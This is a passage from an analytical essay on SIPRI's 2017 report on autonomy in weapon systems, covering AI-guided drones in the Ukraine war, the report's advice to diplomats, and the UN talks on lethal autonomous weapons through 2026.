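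The war in Ukraine has since brought machine learning into deployed weapons. Much of the autonomy in Ukrainian drones is terminal guidance, where a pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, describes software that stores an image of a target and stays locked on even if the target moves. It found that Russia and Ukraine had both increasingly focused on such drones since at least mid-2023.

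Terminal guidance seems to make first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, much more effective. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that it raised their hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, mainly because the drone no longer needs a stable radio link or a highly skilled pilot. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), CSIS found that one or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine. These figures draw on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, so they are best read as rough estimates.

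With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target, but automatic target recognition (ATR) has improved too. It can now work at up to two kilometres, according to The Decoder. Breaking Defense reports that Ukraine trained publicly available AI models on classified battlefield data. Images from the war overcame the shortage of training data, one of the two obstacles that SIPRI had identified.

There is much less sign that anyone has overcome the other obstacle, unpredictability. Russia applies available AI tools, tests them in combat and scales up what works, according to Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), which summarises another CSIS report. Combat testing shows whether a weapon hits targets often enough to be useful, but it does not give the assurance about rare and unforeseen situations that verification is meant to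 provide.

Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 forecast was thus roughly right for its first few years, but they wrongly assumed that armed forces would wait for better verification. They did write that adoption could speed up significantly, but only with a drastic change in global security and a major war between modern militaries. They also correctly expected small, cheap platforms to lead adoption. They worried most about weapons that keep learning after deployment, whereas the Ukrainian models that Breaking Defense describes learned from data that people had already collected.

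Clutter is still a problem for targeting software. An interviewee in *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, published by CEPA, another Washington think tank, says that trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check its choices. CEPA also found that simpler drones trailing a fibre-optic cable still dominated the battlefield. The cable defeats jamming while leaving the pilot in control, which weakens the case that jamming makes autonomous attack unavoidable.

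### Cheap munitions and swarms

In 2017 the United States and Israel dominated the market for loitering munitions, while Iran, Poland and Turkey were developing their own. Today a small workshop can make something similar. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes turning an FPV drone into a "kamikaze drone" by adding an improvised explosive. SIPRI's 30-minute rule would probably have excluded most of these drones from its dataset.

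Autonomy has also become an add-on. Ukrainian companies develop navigation, target-recognition and final-approach software that works on many platforms, and The Decoder reports that one navigation module costs $50 to $100. Two drones that look identical may therefore have very different abilities. This strengthens SIPRI's case for judging autonomy by function, but it makes a dataset organised by weapon model much harder to maintain.

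Swarms have advanced less clearly. In 2016 the Pentagon launched 103 tiny Perdix drones from fighter jets, and the US Navy had 13 boats surround a vessel while one person supervised them. Both were demonstrations. Boulanin and Verbruggen noted that weak batteries limited small drones and that an intelligent enemy might deceive or jam a swarm.

Ukraine now fields drones with target recognition, strike coordination and "swarm intelligence", according to *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025), a report from the KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics. This suggests that swarming has moved beyond demonstrations. But "swarm intelligence" could mean anything from drones sharing a route to drones dividing targets among themselves. The latter matters most for human control.

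### Attacks without human approval

There is much more evidence that weapons can attack by themselves than that they have done so. Active protection systems are the clearest exception. They are designed to intercept projectiles without human approval, and Israel and Russia have used them in combat.

Attacks on people or vehicles are harder to document, because a wreck may look much the same whether or not someone approved the strike. Developers of Ukrainian drones have been fairly cautious in their claims. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, one described the current state as "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. Another thought both sides already had the more advanced capability but did not yet use it widely.

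The best-known earlier case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions had attacked retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel called them lethal autonomous weapons systems, programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. But it did not show that a Kargu-2 had selected a particular target by itself, or that such an attack had killed anyone. The manufacturer maintains that an operator has to authorise each strike. The case remains contested and is weak evidence that an autonomous attack took place.

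The evidence is stronger for an attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites the New York Times. The investigators found an Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition software with readable code, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026).

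This physical evidence is far better than a brochure, but it comes from one side in a war, and recognition software alone cannot show whether an operator was watching and could have intervened. Still, the drone probably selected its target without a person's approval. If so, an offensive weapon chose its own target in a city, although Boulanin and Verbruggen thought armed forces let such weapons do this only when attacking air defences.

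## The report's advice to diplomats and its use in the UN weapons talks

The SIPRI report ends with eight recommendations to the GGE. Most concern what delegates should study and whom they should consult, and none addresses whether to adopt a ban.

### What to discuss

Boulanin and Verbruggen applied the functional approach to the talks in two recommendations. They advised delegates to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of LAWS, and to ask how autonomy changes human control instead of concentrating on "full" autonomy. They thought the new wording could create a "much more consensual and constructive basis for discussion".

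*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that the focus on full autonomy did not match what armed forces were planning. The Pentagon, which according to the report had the only clearly stated strategy on autonomy, wanted machines that complement human decisions. The report adds that no weapon will ever be fully autonomous, since people write its program and limit its freedom of action. This is true but offers little reassurance, because someone who programmed a weapon years earlier had no part in judging a particular attack. It is more useful to ask, as the report also does, when and where people now make decisions in war and how much control they should keep.

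Boulanin and Verbruggen also advise delegates to consider swarming and intelligence processing as well as targeting. It is unclear how anyone would control a large swarm. Progress in one function can also spread to another. Image-processing software written for navigation, for example, may later help a weapon recognise targets, so delegates who follow only targeting might notice such advances late.

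Boulanin and Verbruggen made a separate recommendation on machine learning because delegates seemed to have little idea what it was or how it worked. They wanted the GGE to clarify the difference between "offline" learning, which ends before deployment, and "online" learning, which continues during use. They also wanted it to examine the use of deep learning, a form of machine learning with many-layered networks, to train target-recognition software. States would need to understand such software for the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. This was good advice, because the war in Ukraine soon brought machine learning into target recognition.

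The report recommends case studies to keep the legal and ethical debate close to real weapons. It suggests loitering munitions because they were offensive and already in use. Delegates could discuss how the complexity of the area, the loitering time and the operator's role during the search affect whether using one is lawful and morally acceptable. A munition that searches for radars over a desert for ten minutes raises different questions from one that searches over a city for nine hours, even if the software is identical. The report's other suggested case is a swarm of small drones, which armed forces had tested but not formally deployed, and which might require a new way of commanding weapons.

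### Learning from civilian industry

The last three recommendations rest on the finding that civilian companies led innovation in autonomy. The most influential were technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Baidu, and carmakers such as Toyota. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that five of the largest American defence contractors together spent about $4 billion on research and development, less than half of what Microsoft or Toyota spent in a year.

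Defence companies still mattered, because armed forces could rarely use commercial technology without modifying it. A self-driving supply truck in a war zone, for example, has to work while an enemy tries to deceive it. Large civilian companies also had little reason to accept military bureaucracy, small contracts and strict intellectual property terms.

Boulanin and Verbruggen recommend exchanging experience with the aerospace, car and robotics industries, which faced similar problems. Standards bodies had worked on definitions of autonomy, and commercial aerospace's procedures for testing advanced automation might help with weapon reviews.

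Civilian industry had not agreed on how much control humans should have. Google and Uber wanted cars that might not have a steering wheel, while traditional carmakers preferred to share control between software and driver. The car industry's scale of autonomy also goes up to "full autonomy", the idea that Boulanin and Verbruggen wanted diplomats to put aside.

The report also recommends that the GGE ensure that any controls on weapons do not inhibit civilian innovation. Military and civilian products usually diverge late in development, so the report suggests that any monitoring or regulation focus on that stage. Controls on basic research would be hard to enforce and could do more damage.

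The final recommendation concerns armed groups and terrorists, who could already buy cheap robots with advanced autonomous functions and turn them into weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen called this an imminent humanitarian risk and wanted the GGE to spend some time on it in 2018, although it fell outside the CCW's traditional scope. They mentioned export controls and self-restraint by industry. These measures could conflict with protecting civilian innovation, because hobbyists and small companies use the same parts that a terrorist would buy. The report leaves states to find a balance.

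### Who used the report

SIPRI had good access to the talks. The Netherlands, one of the report's four funders, later chaired the GGE. It also joined Sweden and Switzerland in funding a later SIPRI study, Blanchard and Goussac's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). SIPRI researchers followed the GGE's September 2025 session, and in March 2026 SIPRI held a side event at the GGE with Canada's defence department. Boulanin took part, but the event was about a new report on buying military AI responsibly.

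Campaigners and researchers used the 2017 report. The United Nations Association – UK took figures from it for its briefing, Stop Killer Robots lists it as a resource, and Bode and Huelss cite it on the steps of targeting. Blanchard and Goussac cite its pages on targeting in their first footnote, alongside a Red Cross position paper, though this is SIPRI citing its own work.

These uses do not show that the report changed any government's position. Later agreement with its recommendations does not show this either, because some of its ideas predated it. The Pentagon, for example, defined autonomous weapons in 2012 by what they do without a human operator.

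The report's clearest link to a major participant in the talks is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which Boulanin wrote with colleagues from SIPRI and the Red Cross. The paper proposes limiting a weapon's targets and where and how long it operates, controlling the environment (for example, by keeping civilians away), and arranging for human supervision. These measures resemble the variables that the 2017 report suggested for its case study of loitering munitions. However, the Red Cross had already done its own work on human control, so the resemblance doesn't establish how much the Red Cross took from SIPRI.

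### The talks from 2017 to 2025

The GGE began with four themes: what counts as an autonomous weapon, the legal and ethical problems, the military implications, and how humans and machines interact. In 2019 it adopted 11 guiding principles. They affirm that IHL applies to all weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under two other principles, which match the report's last recommendations, states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring such weapons and should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.

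The principles left open whether states should adopt a treaty, make a political declaration or only clarify existing law. But a growing number of states came to support a "two-tier" approach, according to Blanchard and Goussac, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that could never be lawful and restrict all others. The approach fits SIPRI's view that many weapons with autonomous functions are unproblematic, but it requires states to decide which weapons belong in which tier. SIPRI notes in its 2026 yearbook that they still disagree about this.

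From 2022 states also discussed autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in New York. A resolution in 2023 asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect governments' views, and in 2024 he repeated a call for a binding treaty by 2026. The New York discussions covered human rights, unintended escalation and the spread of these weapons, which the GGE had not addressed. Most states considered such security questions outside the GGE's remit, so SIPRI's advice to discuss misuse by armed groups suited the New York discussions better than the GGE's meetings in Geneva.

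In 2023 the CCW's members gave the GGE the new task of formulating, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. From 2024 the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked through a "rolling text", a draft that delegates revised from session to session.

### A definition by consensus

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted its final report, which defines LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can, without intervention by a human operator, identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

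Under this functional definition, a weapon qualifies because of the tasks it can do without a person, however simple its software. The chair had also written papers on the "critical functions" of LAWS, and these papers appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

The GGE kept the LAWS label that Boulanin and Verbruggen had wanted it to drop. SIPRI has not strictly followed their advice either, since Blanchard and Goussac write about "autonomous weapon systems" throughout. Focusing on autonomous functions while still treating whole weapons as a category has proved easier than the 2017 report suggested.

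The agreed wording leaves much room for dispute. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, but the final report refers to components "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains that the change matters because, under the old wording, a component counted only if the weapon needed it to function. A military weather station would not have counted as part of a missile battery, because the battery can fire without its data.

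The new wording could include looser networks in which one sensor finds a target, a program elsewhere checks it and another device attacks, with different devices doing these jobs the next time. It would then be hard to say in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon. The chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same, but Sari doubts it. If Sari is right, states may have to legally review sensors and analysis software as well as weapons. The GGE would then, perhaps unintentionally, have brought intelligence processing into its scope, as SIPRI had advised.

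The phrase about loss of life could narrow the definition instead. An active protection system that destroys a rocket normally kills nobody, so a strict reading might exclude it. Excluding these systems would remove a large group of the weapons SIPRI counted as able to attack without approval.

Delegates also discussed human control, but this led to a new disputed phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". They debated its meaning at the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

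The functional approach brought some of the consensus that Boulanin and Verbruggen had hoped for. States agreed on a definition based on functions, but agreement took almost nine years, and the definition closely resembles formulas that predate the SIPRI report. It also did not settle the more important disagreement over what the law should require.

### The dispute over a treaty

By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the treaty's parties. However, they had endorsed versions from before the final session, not the text that emerged from it. A larger group of 130 states had at some point supported a binding instrument in general.

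Supporters of a treaty disagreed about how good the final text was. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that it did not fully reflect the progress made but was sufficient to start negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, was more critical and called the GGE's report "heavily watered-down". Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty.

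Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) called the draft definition "workable and principled" and warned states not to narrow it. It also proposed going further than the GGE's elements by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature. Under such rules, a sentry gun could not fire at people by itself, but an autonomous munition could still attack a military radar.

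The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Russia and Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding instrument. But in October 50 states, not including Britain, called for 25 days of negotiations in 2027. They included Germany and France, which had told the 2016 meeting that LAWS did not yet exist.

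The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November 2026. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Løvold describes how supporters gave up one phrase after another during the last night:

- A "protocol" became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
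- At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions.
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" to the end. Løvold, who gave this account of the closed meetings, supports the treaty, but the outcome matches the one reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

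The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Brazil had joined six other countries in proposing negotiations, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

SIPRI's 2017 advice could not have prevented this result, because better concepts can help undecided states but can't persuade a government that understands a proposal and rejects it.

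Supporters have more success in the General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions do not bind states, and at least 33 of the 163 were not on Automated Decision Research's list of 130 states that favour a binding instrument.

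### SIPRI's advice since 2017

SIPRI's more recent advice is less about technology and more about how states can reach an agreement. For their 2025 study, Blanchard and Goussac confidentially interviewed representatives of states from every UN regional group. They found that governments weigh many considerations but rarely raise them in the talks, which makes the debate look like a simple choice for or against a treaty.

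They therefore recommend that states consider all the options and be open about their views. Blanchard also calls for openness in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. Openness might help undecided governments find partners, but it would probably not have changed much in November 2026, when Russia's objection was clear.

Blanchard and Goussac also advise states that want an instrument to build on the rolling text, whatever form or forum they prefer. States can still follow this advice after the review conference, because they could take the GGE's text elsewhere. Løvold thinks those serious about protecting people will now have to do so. Outside the CCW, supporters could agree on binding rules without Russia or the United States, but neither country would have to join.

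The 2017 report's last recommendation is to consider the risks of AI in all decisions to use force, not only in targeting by the weapon itself. SIPRI developed this advice in a June 2025 report that compared autonomous weapons with decision-support systems, which help people choose targets but leave the attack to them. A person using such a system may formally approve every attack and still depend heavily on software to decide whom to hit. The 2025 report recommended exploring whether decision-support systems need a separate international process.
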